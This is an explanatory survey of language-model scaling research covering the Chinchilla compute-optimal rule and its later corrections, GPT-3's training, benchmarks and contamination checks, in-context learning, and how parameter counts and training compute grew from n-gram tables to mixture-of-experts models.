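Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, measured the best division again at DeepMind. They trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters, most of them larger than 500 million, whereas many of Kaplan and colleagues' models had fewer than 100 million. They estimated the rule in three ways:

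1. They trained models of many sizes, each for four different lengths of time, and recorded which one had the lowest loss at each level of compute. The best size grew as C^0.50.
2. They fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of different sizes on each. Plotted against size, the losses for one budget form a valley, because a small model has too few parameters and a large one sees too little text. The bottom of the valley moved as C^0.49.
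3. They fitted a formula with the same form as that of Rosenfeld and colleagues to all the final losses, and calculated the best size from its constants. The result was C^0.46.

Such a rule follows from the formula. If N rises by 1 percent on a fixed compute budget, D must fall by about 1 percent. The term A/N^α then shrinks by about α percent, and B/D^β grows by about β percent. At the best size, the decrease in the first term equals the increase in the second, so the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)). If the two exponents are equal, parameters and text should grow equally fast, each by a factor of about 3.2 when the budget grows tenfold.

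Hoffmann and colleagues tested the new rule by comparing two models trained with about the same compute. Gopher, DeepMind's existing model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The new model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
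| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 60.0 | 67.6 |
| 62 varied tasks from BIG-bench | 54.4 | 65.1 |
| High-school reading comprehension (RACE-h) | 71.6 | 82.3 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 74.5 | 77.4 |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 79.2 | 80.8 |

Chinchilla also beat a model with 530 billion parameters on nearly every test they shared, and it cost much less to run because it was smaller. The comparison with Gopher is not perfectly controlled, since Chinchilla also had a better training algorithm and a slightly different tokenizer. DeepMind could also afford only this one pair at full scale, so the hundreds of smaller runs are better evidence for the rule.

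By the new rule, the largest models of 2020 and 2021 were trained on far too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 175 billion parameters needed 3.7 trillion tokens, twelve times as many as GPT-3 was trained on. Their results still supported the idea that scale improves prediction, but a higher parameter count alone no longer showed that a developer had used its compute well.

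### An error in the third method

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published did not fit their own practice. For a budget like Chinchilla's, it recommended about 70 tokens per parameter instead of 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, set out to check it. They had no access to the original data, so they reconstructed about 240 training runs from a chart in the paper, reading size and compute from each point's position and loss from its colour. Their fit was

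L(N, D) = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

The original constants were 1.693 for the floor, 406 and 0.339 for parameters, and 411 and 0.285 for data. The program that Hoffmann and colleagues used to fit the curve stopped before it reached the best values, as one of them later confirmed. They also reported implausibly small margins of error. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs. The corrected formula recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with the first two methods.

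| Estimate | Parameters grow as | Tokens grow as | Increase for ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | C^0.73 | C^0.27 | 5.4 × parameters, 1.9 × tokens |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, training curves | C^0.50 | C^0.50 | 3.2 × parameters, 3.2 × tokens |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, fixed budgets | C^0.49 | C^0.51 | 3.1 × parameters, 3.2 × tokens |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 | 2.9 × parameters, 3.5 × tokens |
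| Besiroglu and colleagues, corrected formula | C^0.51 | C^0.49 | 3.3 × parameters, 3.1 × tokens |

The corrected formula also shows why Chinchilla did better than Gopher. For Gopher, the parameter term is 0.050 and the data term is 0.132, which gives a loss of 2.00. For Chinchilla, the terms are 0.081 and 0.075, which gives 1.97. Compared with Chinchilla, Gopher's extra parameters lowered its loss by 0.031, but its smaller training set raised it by 0.057.

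### Why the two allocation rules differed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference from Kaplan and colleagues' results to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually during training, and the final loss is lowest if the rate reaches its minimum just as training ends. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule, designed for about 130 billion tokens, for all their models. A model they evaluated after 10 billion tokens therefore still had a high learning rate, so its loss was worse than it could have been. This made short training look less effective than it was.

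This effect is real but was not the main cause. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the older result, then changed the procedure one step at a time, in over 900 training runs. It started from Kaplan and colleagues' raw exponent of 0.88, which an adjustment for batch size had reduced to 0.73. The table shows its results on one collection of web text.

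| Procedure | Exponent for parameters |
|---|---|
| As in Kaplan and colleagues, before adjustment | 0.84 |
| Also counting the output layer's compute | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning batch size and learning rate for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

Kaplan and colleagues left the output layer out of their compute totals. The output layer accounts for about 10 percent of the compute in the larger models that Porian and colleagues trained, but about 90 percent in the smallest.

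Kaplan and colleagues raised the learning rate from near zero over an initial warm-up period of 1.6 billion tokens, which was longer than the ideal training run for many small models. Those models needed extra text just to finish the warm-up, so small compute budgets seemed to require a lot of text, and the need for text seemed to grow slowly as budgets rose. The batches were also too large for small models, which received only a few hundred updates.

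The last row shows that the learning rate schedule was not an essential cause, because the exponent of 0.50 appeared without learning rate decay. Decay still improved the loss, especially in larger runs.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, used calculation to reach a similar conclusion about how parameters are counted. Suppose that equal growth is correct and compute rises a hundredfold, so total parameters and tokens each rise tenfold. In a very small model, nearly all the parameters are in the embedding table, whose size is proportional to the network's width, so the width also rises tenfold. If the number of layers rises in proportion to the width, the remaining parameters grow with the cube of the width, or a thousandfold. Counting only these parameters and the compute spent on them gives a thousandfold rise in size and a ten-thousandfold rise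 in compute, so the exponent relating size to compute appears to be 0.75 instead of the true 0.5.

Kaplan and colleagues trained both such tiny networks and larger ones. When Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate the whole range of sizes, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five models with at most 4.6 million parameters and found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. The counting method is probably only part of the explanation, because Porian and colleagues, working at nearly the scale of the original experiments, still needed the warm-up and the tuning to close the gap.

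### How much a floor changes the forecast

Kaplan and colleagues fitted their compute law without a floor, so it predicts that loss falls by 11 percent with every tenfold increase in compute. The corrected Chinchilla formula has a floor of 1.817, and only the part of the loss above it can shrink. This part falls roughly as C^−0.178, or by about a third for ten times the compute. The formula puts the Chinchilla model's loss at 0.157 above the floor. Ten times the compute would reduce this excess to about 0.104, so the total loss would fall by less than 3 percent.

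Progress therefore looks slow or fast depending on whether it is measured by total loss or by distance from the floor. Chinchilla's total loss could never be halved, but only about 50 times the compute would halve its distance from the floor. Kaplan and colleagues had suggested that even a small reduction in this distance might bring a large improvement in quality.

The loss floor is an extrapolation, because no model has reached it. The original and corrected estimates of the floor differ by 0.12, nearly as much as the gap between Chinchilla's loss and the corrected estimate. Forecasts of how much further loss can fall are therefore much less certain than the rule for dividing a compute budget between model size and data.

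### Why loss follows a power law

Kaplan and colleagues had no solid theory for any of their laws and found the dependence on model size and compute "especially mysterious". One possible explanation is that text contains a few very common patterns and a long tail of rarer ones. Suppose the r-th most important pattern contributes to the loss in proportion to r^−(1+k), and a model learns patterns in order of importance. After it has learned n of them, the loss from the rest is roughly proportional to n^−k. If n grows in proportion to the number of parameters, this loss falls as a power of model size. Zhao's book on the theory of deep learning, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), includes long tails of this general kind among the mechanisms behind power laws.

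Word frequencies roughly follow a power law, known as Zipf's law after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, which makes the explanation plausible for language. But the exponent k comes from the assumed tail, so the argument explains the shape of the curve better than its steepness. Zhao also warns that a scaling law may summarise behaviour without fully explaining what causes it.

Theorists have had some success deriving the allocation rule. Porian and colleagues cite two analyses from 2024, one of a simplified form of linear regression and one of data generated by very wide two-layer networks. Both give an exponent of one half for model size, as in Chinchilla. One of the teams conjectured that this value is universal, but neither analysis covers transformers trained on real text.

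Another open problem is that many proofs apply to simpler measures of error, such as the squared difference between prediction and truth, and do not extend to cross-entropy loss. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, propose that only part of the loss follows a power law. They record the correct token's rank among all the tokens the model could choose, and split the loss exactly into three parts. The first measures how widely those ranks are spread, the second how well the model's probabilities match its actual pattern of errors, and the third its overall confidence. Across 32 models, they found that only the first part reliably followed a power law. Its share of the loss shrinks as models grow, which they believe is why loss falls more slowly than expected in very large models.

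The evidence for this is modest. Across all the models, a power law explained 90 percent of the variation in the first part of the loss on a standard web text, and 87 percent of the variation in the total loss. Within two of the three model families, it fitted the total loss slightly better than the first part on that text. A constant floor in the loss would also make a pure power law appear to slow down, even if the loss were not split.

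Even without an accepted theory, the laws can predict new runs well when developers tune all their models with equal care. Porian and colleagues used their final procedure to choose the size and settings of a 901-million-parameter model, which they trained with about three times the compute of the largest runs in their fit. Its loss fell on the predicted curve. But a law can fit closely and still fail to extrapolate. When they reproduced Kaplan and colleagues' procedure, a power law explained 99.9 percent of the variation in the best model size, even though its exponent was far too high for large models.

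## GPT-3 as a test of the scaling laws

In May 2020, four months after Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws, OpenAI tested them at a much larger scale. Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier dense language model, and compared it with seven smaller versions. They hypothesized that loss would keep following the power law, and it did so closely. They also hypothesized that larger models would be better at few-shot learning, which means doing a task from a handful of examples in the prompt, with no change to the parameters. This held for most tasks, but on a few, even GPT-3 did little better than guessing.

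### Eight models and their compute

All eight models trained on 300 billion tokens from the same mixture of text. They share GPT-2's design, except that in alternate layers each token attends only to nearby tokens. They can process up to 2,048 tokens at once, twice as many as GPT-2.

| Parameters | Layers | Training compute (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 12 | 2.6 |
| 350 million | 24 | 7.4 |
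| 760 million | 24 | 16 |
| 1.3 billion | 24 | 28 |
| 2.7 billion | 32 | 55 |
| 6.7 billion | 32 | 139 |
| 13 billion | 40 | 268 |
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 96 | 3,640 |

The rule C ≈ 6ND reproduces the last figure, but this is not an independent check, because Brown and colleagues used the same rule. The rule omits the work of comparing tokens with one another, which they estimated at less than 10 percent of the total for most such models.

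GPT-3 took nearly ten times as much compute as the largest T5. The GPT-3 models were also large for the amount of text they processed. The version with 2.7 billion parameters took about as much compute as RoBERTa, which was much smaller but processed far more tokens. Under Kaplan and colleagues' allocation rule, GPT-3's compute would have gone to an even larger model (roughly 300 billion parameters) trained on less text (roughly 150 billion tokens).

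Every model was trained on the same amount of text, so differences between their scores come mainly from size. This design could not show how much a longer training run would have helped.

### Filtering the web

Most of GPT-3's training text came from Common Crawl, the public web archive that had already supplied text for Google's T5 and the largest n-gram models. Brown and colleagues started with 45 terabytes of compressed text and kept 570 gigabytes, about 410 billion tokens.

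To choose the documents, OpenAI trained a simple classifier to distinguish samples of good text, including WebText, Wikipedia and books, from unfiltered web pages. The classifier gave each document a score s between 0 and 1, and the published rule amounts to keeping a document at random with probability (2 − s)^−9. A document with a score of 1 was always kept, one with 0.9 had a 42 percent chance, and one with 0.5 had a chance of less than 3 percent. The randomness let in a few documents unlike the samples of good text. OpenAI also removed near-duplicates, which shrank the datasets by about 10 percent on average.

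They then added smaller collections that they considered better, and sampled these more often than their size alone would justify.

| Source | Tokens (billions) | Share of training text | Passes through the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered Common Crawl | 410 | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText, enlarged | 19 | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books, first collection | 12 | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books, second collection | 55 | 8% | 0.43 |
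| English Wikipedia | 3 | 3% | 3.4 |

GPT-3's training covered less than half of the filtered web pages but went through Wikipedia about three times. Repetition carries some risk of overfitting, which Brown and colleagues accepted in order to train on better text. The published figures do not quite agree, since 22 percent of 300 billion tokens would be about 3.5 passes through WebText.

### The loss kept falling

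To test the first hypothesis, Brown and colleagues plotted each model's loss on held-out text against the compute used to train it so far. They included six tiny extra models, the smallest with 100,000 parameters. The lowest loss at each level of compute followed the power law that Kaplan and colleagues had found, and they saw "only a slight (if any) departure" from it as compute increased by another factor of 100.

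*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) gives the exponent of this trend as 0.048, close to the earlier law's 0.050. The loss fell by about 20 percent over the two added powers of ten. If the loss had been about to level off at GPT-2's size, the curve would have flattened visibly within this range.

GPT-3 also showed little overfitting. Its loss was somewhat lower on training text than on held-out text, but this gap hardly grew with model size or training time, so most of it probably came from the held-out text being harder to predict. On the Penn Treebank, a standard test collection older than the modern web, GPT-3 reached a perplexity of 20.5 without training on it, compared with 35.8 for GPT-2.

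Brown and colleagues remark elsewhere in the paper that one can perhaps detect a slight bend in the line, which a floor in the loss would produce. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (October 2020) added such a floor to the formula and found that the same form described models of images, video and mathematical problems. When fine-tuned to classify pictures, its image models kept improving with size even after their prediction loss had come close to its floor, which was a reason not to equate a flattening loss with an end to progress.

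A single exponent may also hide a change of slope. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* found that one power law fit its training runs poorly, and fitted an exponent of 0.115 at small scales and 0.032 at large ones. Values near 0.05, such as GPT-3's, might then be averages over two phases. Zhao advises treating a scaling law as a local fit, since the slope can differ between ranges.

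### Zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot tests

For the second hypothesis, Brown and colleagues tested the models in three ways:

- **Zero-shot:** the prompt contains an instruction in ordinary language and no examples.
- **One-shot:** the prompt also contains one worked example.
- **Few-shot:** the prompt contains as many examples as fit, usually between 10 and 100.

As with GPT-2, the parameters stay fixed and the model performs each task by continuing a text. A few-shot prompt for translation, for example, contains 64 translated sentences. For most multiple-choice questions, the testing program calculates the average probability per token that the model assigns to each option and picks the option with the highest average.

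Fine-tuning typically requires thousands of labelled examples for each task, while a person usually needs only an instruction or an example or two. Fine-tuned models can also learn accidental patterns from a narrow set of examples, so their test scores may exaggerate how well they would do the task outside the test.

Brown and colleagues use the term "in-context learning" for a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt. They expected this ability to grow with model size because it depends on absorbing many skills during training, and larger models had learned more in other respects.

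### Trivia questions and missing words

On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3 percent correctly zero-shot, 68.0 percent one-shot and 71.2 percent few-shot, without access to any documents. A fine-tuned T5 with 11 billion parameters, also without documents, had scored 50.1 percent, and a fine-tuned system that searched 21 million documents for the answer had scored 68.0 percent.

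On LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2 percent zero-shot, 72.5 percent one-shot and 86.4 percent few-shot. The previous record was Turing-NLG's 68.0 percent. Nothing in an ordinary passage indicates that the answer must be exactly one word that ends the sentence, so a language model gives some probability to sensible but longer continuations. Brown and colleagues therefore rewrote the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises. Several examples made the format clear to the models, but a single example seems to have interfered with their predictions, since no model size scored higher one-shot than zero-shot.

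The table shows how scores, in percent, varied with model size. WebQuestions is another set of factual questions, and SuperGLUE is a collection of eight language tasks.

| Test | Setting | 125 million | 1.3 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Zero-shot | 4.2 | 19.7 | 41.8 | 64.3 |
| TriviaQA | Few-shot | 7.0 | 32.1 | 57.5 | 71.2 |
| WebQuestions | Zero-shot | 1.8 | 4.6 | 8.2 | 14.4 |
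| WebQuestions | Few-shot | 5.5 | 19.6 | 33.5 | 41.5 |
| LAMBADA | Zero-shot | 42.7 | 63.6 | 72.5 | 76.2 |
| LAMBADA | Few-shot | 22.0 | 57.0 | 81.3 | 86.4 |
| SuperGLUE | Zero-shot | 40.6 | 49.6 | 54.4 | 58.2 |
| SuperGLUE | Few-shot | 50.2 | 60.0 | 66.9 | 73.2 |

On WebQuestions, the benefit of examples grew from 4 points in the smallest model to 27 in GPT-3, the largest. On LAMBADA, the examples lowered the smallest model's score by 21 points and raised GPT-3's by 10. On TriviaQA, however, the benefit rose to 16 points at 13 billion parameters and then fell to 7 in GPT-3.

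Few-shot scores, averaged over 42 tests, rose faster with model size than zero-shot scores did. The AI Index (2021), an annual report from Stanford University, reprinted the chart of these averages and took it as a sign that large models can do surprisingly well with minimal context. But Brown and colleagues warned against treating the average as a rigorous benchmark.

The largest improvement in translation was into English. GPT-3 scored 21.2 BLEU zero-shot and 39.2 few-shot from French to English, compared with GPT-2's 11.5. About 7 percent of the words in GPT-3's training text were in languages other than English, whereas OpenAI had tried to remove such text for GPT-2. GPT-3 scored 39.5 from Romanian to English but only 21.0 from English to Romanian. A possible cause of this gap is the tokenizer, which OpenAI had built for GPT-2's almost entirely English text and reused for GPT-3.

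### Arithmetic and scrambled words

Brown and colleagues also invented tasks that were unlikely to have appeared in the training data. One group consisted of arithmetic questions such as "What is 48 plus 76?", which the model had to answer exactly. The table gives few-shot accuracy in percent.

| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5 | 0.6 |
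| 2.7 billion | 8.9 | 0.8 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9 | 0.9 |
| 13 billion | 55.5 | 8.4 |
| 175 billion | 100.0 | 80.4 |

Loss fell smoothly over the same range of sizes, so no one could have predicted from the loss curve alone when the models would learn to add. It is unclear how sudden the change was, because GPT-3 has 13 times as many parameters as the next largest model tested, with none in between. Researchers later disputed whether such jumps are real or a product of all-or-nothing scoring.

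GPT-3 was less accurate on harder arithmetic problems. It solved about a quarter of four-digit additions and subtractions, a tenth of five-digit ones and 29 percent of two-digit multiplications. Memorised answers probably explain little of its success, because a search of the training text found only 17 of 2,000 three-digit additions and 2 of 2,000 three-digit subtractions. Its wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one, which suggests that it was using some version of the standard procedure.

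In another group of tasks, the model had to restore a distorted word. When the letters had been rotated, as in "lyinevitab" for "inevitably", GPT-3 restored 38 percent of words when given 100 examples and under 4 percent when given none. When stray punctuation and spaces had been inserted between the letters, it restored 67 percent with 100 examples and 8 percent with none. None of the models tested could restore words spelled backwards. These tasks are hard for GPT-3 because it processes text as tokens rather than as separate letters.

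To test longer text, Brown and colleagues asked about 80 people per model to distinguish real news articles of about 200 words from generated ones. Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. Participants were right 86 percent of the time when the generated articles came from a deliberately bad model, 76 percent when they came from the smallest version of GPT-3, and 52 percent when they came from the largest.

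### Where GPT-3 failed

On many established tests GPT-3 was far behind smaller systems that researchers had fine-tuned. Scores are in percent or on an equivalent scale.

| Test | Task | GPT-3, few-shot | Best fine-tuned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, round 3 | Judging whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it, or neither | 40.2 | 48.3 |
| WiC | Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 49.4 | 76.1 |
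| QuAC | Answering a student's questions about a passage | 44.3 | 74.4 |
| RACE-h | High-school reading comprehension | 46.8 | 90.0 |
| DROP | Questions about a passage that involve numbers | 36.5 | 89.1 |
| ARC, harder set | School science questions | 51.5 | 78.5 |
| SuperGLUE | Average of eight language tasks | 71.8 | 89.0 |

On ANLI, whose questions people wrote specifically to defeat language models, all the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored about 33 percent, the same as guessing. GPT-3 itself did clearly better than that only in the third of the test's three rounds. On WiC, where guessing would give 50 percent, Brown and colleagues tried several ways of phrasing the task and none worked. On QuAC, GPT-3 was 13 points behind a system built on ELMo, the LSTM-based model of 2018. On high-school reading comprehension, fine-tuned BERT-style models with at most 3.9 billion parameters had scored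 nearly twice as high as GPT-3.

Many of these tasks require comparing two pieces of text or rereading a passage. Brown and colleagues suggested that GPT-3 was at a disadvantage because it reads only from left to right, unlike BERT. This is plausible, since Devlin and colleagues' left-to-right version of BERT did worse than the original. But nobody had trained a model of GPT-3's size that reads in both directions, so the explanation remained a conjecture.

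The comparison is also uneven, because the fine-tuned systems had far more examples. On SuperGLUE, the larger version of BERT learned from 125,000 labelled examples and scored 69.0. GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task, and needed fewer than eight per task to overtake BERT. This supports the idea that scale can partly replace labelled data, but not that it had made fine-tuning unnecessary. According to the AI Index, Microsoft's DeBERTa soon reached 90.3 on SuperGLUE, just above the human baseline of 89.8.

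### Test questions in the training text

A model trained on much of the web may have memorised some of the tests. Before training GPT-3, Brown and colleagues tried to prevent this by searching the training text for runs of 13 words that also appeared in a test. They deleted each match along with some of the text around it. However, a bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books, and they discovered it only after training, when retraining the model would have cost too much.

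Instead, the researchers estimated how much the overlap between test and training data had affected GPT-3's scores. For each test, they flagged every example that shared a run of words, usually 8 to 13 words long, with any training document, and scored GPT-3 again on the rest. If memorization had inflated the original score, the score on the unflagged examples should be lower.

| Test | Examples flagged | Score on all examples | Score on unflagged examples |
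|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 17% | 71.2 | 71.3 |
| LAMBADA | 43% | 86.4 | 86.0 |
| PIQA, everyday physics | 29% | 82.3 | 79.3 |
| Winograd, resolving pronouns | 60% | 88.6 | 86.2 |
| German to English (BLEU) | 25% | 43.0 | 40.8 |
| DROP | 93% | 36.5 | 29.5 |

On a quarter of the tests the procedure flagged more than half of the examples, yet most scores hardly changed. Many matches were harmless. For DROP, every match that Brown and colleagues inspected contained the passage but not the questions or answers. The Winograd result was more suspect, because 132 of the 273 puzzles were in the training text, though in a different format. Brown and colleagues marked the Winograd and PIQA scores with an asterisk. They left out several language modelling tests, including the One Billion Word Benchmark and those based on Wikipedia, because GPT-3 had trained on much or nearly all of the material.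 GPT-3's perplexity therefore cannot be compared with that of the 2016 LSTMs on the One Billion Word Benchmark, which had made those models famous.

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the unflagged examples may be easier or harder than the flagged ones, which could hide the effect of memorisation or imitate it. On PIQA, a model 25 times smaller lost about as much accuracy as GPT-3 on the unflagged examples, although it had much less capacity to memorise, so the flagged examples were probably easier. A search for identical runs of words can also miss reworded questions. The analysis makes it unlikely that memorised answers account for the overall rise with size, but it cannot rule out that they raised some individual scores.

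### What prediction alone might not provide

Despite these results, Brown and colleagues wrote that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits", where "self-supervised" means learning from unlabeled text. They still disagreed with a recent paper that called further expansion of hardware and data the wrong path.

They gave several reasons. The training objective gives every token equal weight, whether it is a key fact or a filler word. A useful assistant has to act towards a goal, not just predict text. And a model trained only on text lacks the experience of seeing the world or acting in it. They proposed learning the objective from people, fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, and adding images.

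GPT-3 also needed far more training text than a person encounters in a lifetime. Its longer compositions sometimes repeated or contradicted themselves, and it had trouble with simple physical questions, such as whether cheese melts in the fridge. Its text reproduced stereotypes from its training data, and its size made it expensive and inconvenient to run.

### Learning a task or recognising it

Brown and colleagues were also unsure how few-shot learning works. GPT-3 might learn a new task from the examples in a prompt, or it might only use them to identify which task to perform among those it already knows. They thought the answer could vary by task. GPT-3 must have learned to translate during training, since a few dozen sentence pairs are not enough to learn French, but it may have learned from the prompt how to unscramble words.

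In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) separated the two possibilities on 16 classification tasks, using four sizes of GPT-3 and two other model families. Suppose the task is to label film reviews as positive or negative. In one condition, they gave the examples random labels. The model could still recognise the task from the reviews and the words "positive" and "negative", but it could not learn the correct answers from the examples. In another, they removed the instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, so the model had to learn from the examples which number went with which kind of review.

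With random labels, even the 350-million-parameter version of GPT-3 scored about 10 points above chance after eight examples, and accuracy stayed roughly flat with larger models or more examples. With arbitrary numbers as labels, small models did poorly, but accuracy rose steeply with both model size and the number of examples. After 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 did as well with the numbers as with correct, meaningful labels.

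This supports a stricter version of the second hypothesis, because larger models improved at learning from the prompt while their ability to recognise a task hardly changed. The effect was weaker for harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Pan and colleagues also could not rule out that large models match even arbitrary labels to concepts they already have, which would be an advanced form of recognition.

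Increasing model size may not be the only way to improve this ability. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that, during pretraining, a model's ability to recognise tasks competes with its ability to learn them, and that few-shot performance was worse where this competition was stronger. Two small models, combined adaptively, outperformed a single model with more than twice as many parameters.

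## How fast models grew, by three different measures

How fast language models grew depends on whether one counts parameters, training tokens or training compute. GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, but it stored fewer numbers than Google's 2007 n-gram system and was trained on less text.

### From count tables to GPT-3

The compute figures in the table come from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, and from Brown and colleagues. Where their figures differ, the table gives both. Token counts include repeated passes through the text, except where marked "per pass". Token counts marked ≈ are the compute divided by six times the number of parameters.

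| Year | Model | Kind | Parameters or stored n-grams | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Google's largest n-gram model | Count table | 300 billion n-grams | 2 trillion | – |
| 2013 | Best single model on the One Billion Word Benchmark | Recurrent network with word sequences | 20 billion | 0.8 billion per pass | – |
| 2016 | Google Brain's LSTM | LSTM | 1.04 billion | 0.8 billion per pass | – |
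| 2017 | Google's mixture-of-experts model | Sparse LSTM | 137 billion | about 100 billion | – |
| 2018 | GPT-1 | Transformer | 117 million | 0.8 billion per pass | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 2018 | BERT, larger | Transformer | 340 million | 250 billion | 2.8 or 5.3 × 10²⁰ |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | Transformer | 1.5 billion | ≈ 210 billion | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
| 2019 | RoBERTa | Transformer | 355 million | 2 trillion | 4.3 or 8.5 × 10²¹ |
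| 2019 | Megatron-LM | Transformer | 8.3 billion | ≈ 180 billion | 9.1 × 10²¹ |
| 2019 | T5 | Transformer | 11 billion | 1 trillion | 3.3 × 10²² |
| 2020 | Turing-NLG | Transformer | 17 billion | ≈ 160 billion | 1.6 × 10²² |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | Transformer | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |

No column rises steadily from top to bottom. The number of stored values fell from 300 billion in 2007 to about 1 billion in 2016, jumped to 137 billion a year later, and then fell to 117 million with GPT-1. Training text fell from 2 trillion tokens in 2007 to 300 billion for GPT-3 in 2020. Many of GPT-3's tokens are pieces of words, so the drop in words was closer to tenfold.

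Only the record parameter count for dense transformers rose steadily. Between GPT-1 in June 2018 and GPT-3 in May 2020, the parameter count rose 1,500-fold, doubling every 2.3 months. Compute rose about 17,000-fold, doubling every 1.7 months. The number of tokens processed did not follow this trend, as RoBERTa processed nearly seven times as many as GPT-3 with a five-hundredth of the parameters. From GPT-2 to GPT-3, compute rose about 160-fold and parameters 117-fold, so nearly all the extra compute went into a larger network rather than more text.

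The compute estimates are rough. RoBERTa took 8 times as much compute as BERT by Brown and colleagues' figures and 30 times as much by Epoch AI's. An error of that size matters little across the table as a whole. Counting sequences of one to five words takes about five additions per token, plus the work of sorting and moving the counts, while training GPT-3 took about a trillion operations per token. Over the whole period, the clearest growth was in the amount of arithmetic per token.

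### A stored count and a parameter

Google's 300 billion n-grams and GPT-3's 175 billion parameters are similar in number but are used differently in prediction. In the patent application by Brants and colleagues, the table stores a relative frequency for each word sequence and can also store precomputed backoff scores. To score a candidate word, the program looks up the five-word sequence that ends in it and backs off to shorter ones if necessary, so it reads at most five entries.

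GPT-3 uses all 175 billion parameters for every token, at two operations each, so one prediction takes about 350 billion operations. That prediction covers the whole vocabulary. The n-gram program must search again for each candidate word, but scoring 50,000 candidates would still take at most 250,000 look-ups.

The two numbers also grow for different reasons. A count table gains an entry whenever a new sequence turns up, so its size largely reflects how much text it covers. Google's table had about one entry for every seven tokens. A neural network's designers choose the number of parameters before training, which then uses all the text to adjust them. Deleting the table's entry for "is a rose" would affect only sentences that contain that phrase, while changing one of GPT-3's parameters can affect predictions about any subject.

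Memory is a fairer way to compare what the two systems store. The n-gram table that researchers built from Common Crawl in 2014 needed about 11 bytes per entry. At that rate, Google's 2007 model would fill more than 3 terabytes, while GPT-3's parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. GPT-3 nevertheless requires vastly more computation.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Parameter counts can mislead even among neural networks. In an ordinary transformer layer, every token passes through the same feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many such networks, called experts, and a small router that scores them for each token. The layer runs only the k experts with the highest scores and combines their outputs:

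y = g₁E₁(x) + … + gₖEₖ(x)

Here x is the token's vector, E₁ to Eₖ are the chosen experts, and g₁ to gₖ are weights that the router calculates from its scores. Suppose a layer has 64 experts with 10 million parameters each and runs two of them per token. It stores 640 million parameters but uses only 20 million for each token. With 128 experts it would store twice as many and still use 20 million, so the arithmetic per token would hardly change.

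In 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google placed a layer of this kind between LSTM layers and reached 137 billion parameters. No dense language model passed that total until GPT-3. Perplexity improved up to 68 billion parameters but was slightly worse at 137 billion, possibly because the network had become too sparse.

Google later applied the method to transformers. GShard, a translation model from June 2020, had 600 billion parameters and used at most two experts per token in each sparse layer. The largest Switch Transformer, from January 2021, had 1.6 trillion parameters and used only one expert per token in each sparse layer. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 8.2 × 10²² operations, about a quarter of GPT-3's total, although it had nine times as many parameters. With that much compute, a dense network of the same size could have been trained on only about 9 billion tokens.

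Mixture of experts increases a model's capacity to store information without increasing the computation, and Brown and colleagues treat it as a separate line of research. This is why they call GPT-3 ten times larger than any previous *non-sparse* language model. They also mention the reverse approach, such as the universal transformer, which adds computation without adding parameters by applying the same layer repeatedly.

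For a sparse model, the rule C ≈ 6ND holds only if N is the number of parameters each token uses. The total number of parameters still affects how much memory the model needs, and extra experts can improve predictions, so neither number alone adequately measures the model's size.

### How fast compute grew

Compute is easier to compare across kinds of neural network, since an addition or multiplication is the same operation in all of them. Danny Hernandez and Dario Amodei, who later led the GPT-3 research, published an influential early measurement in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). They found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years, the pace of Moore's law for computer chips, would have produced a sevenfold increase. From 1959 to 2012, the compute used to train AI systems had doubled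 roughly every two years.

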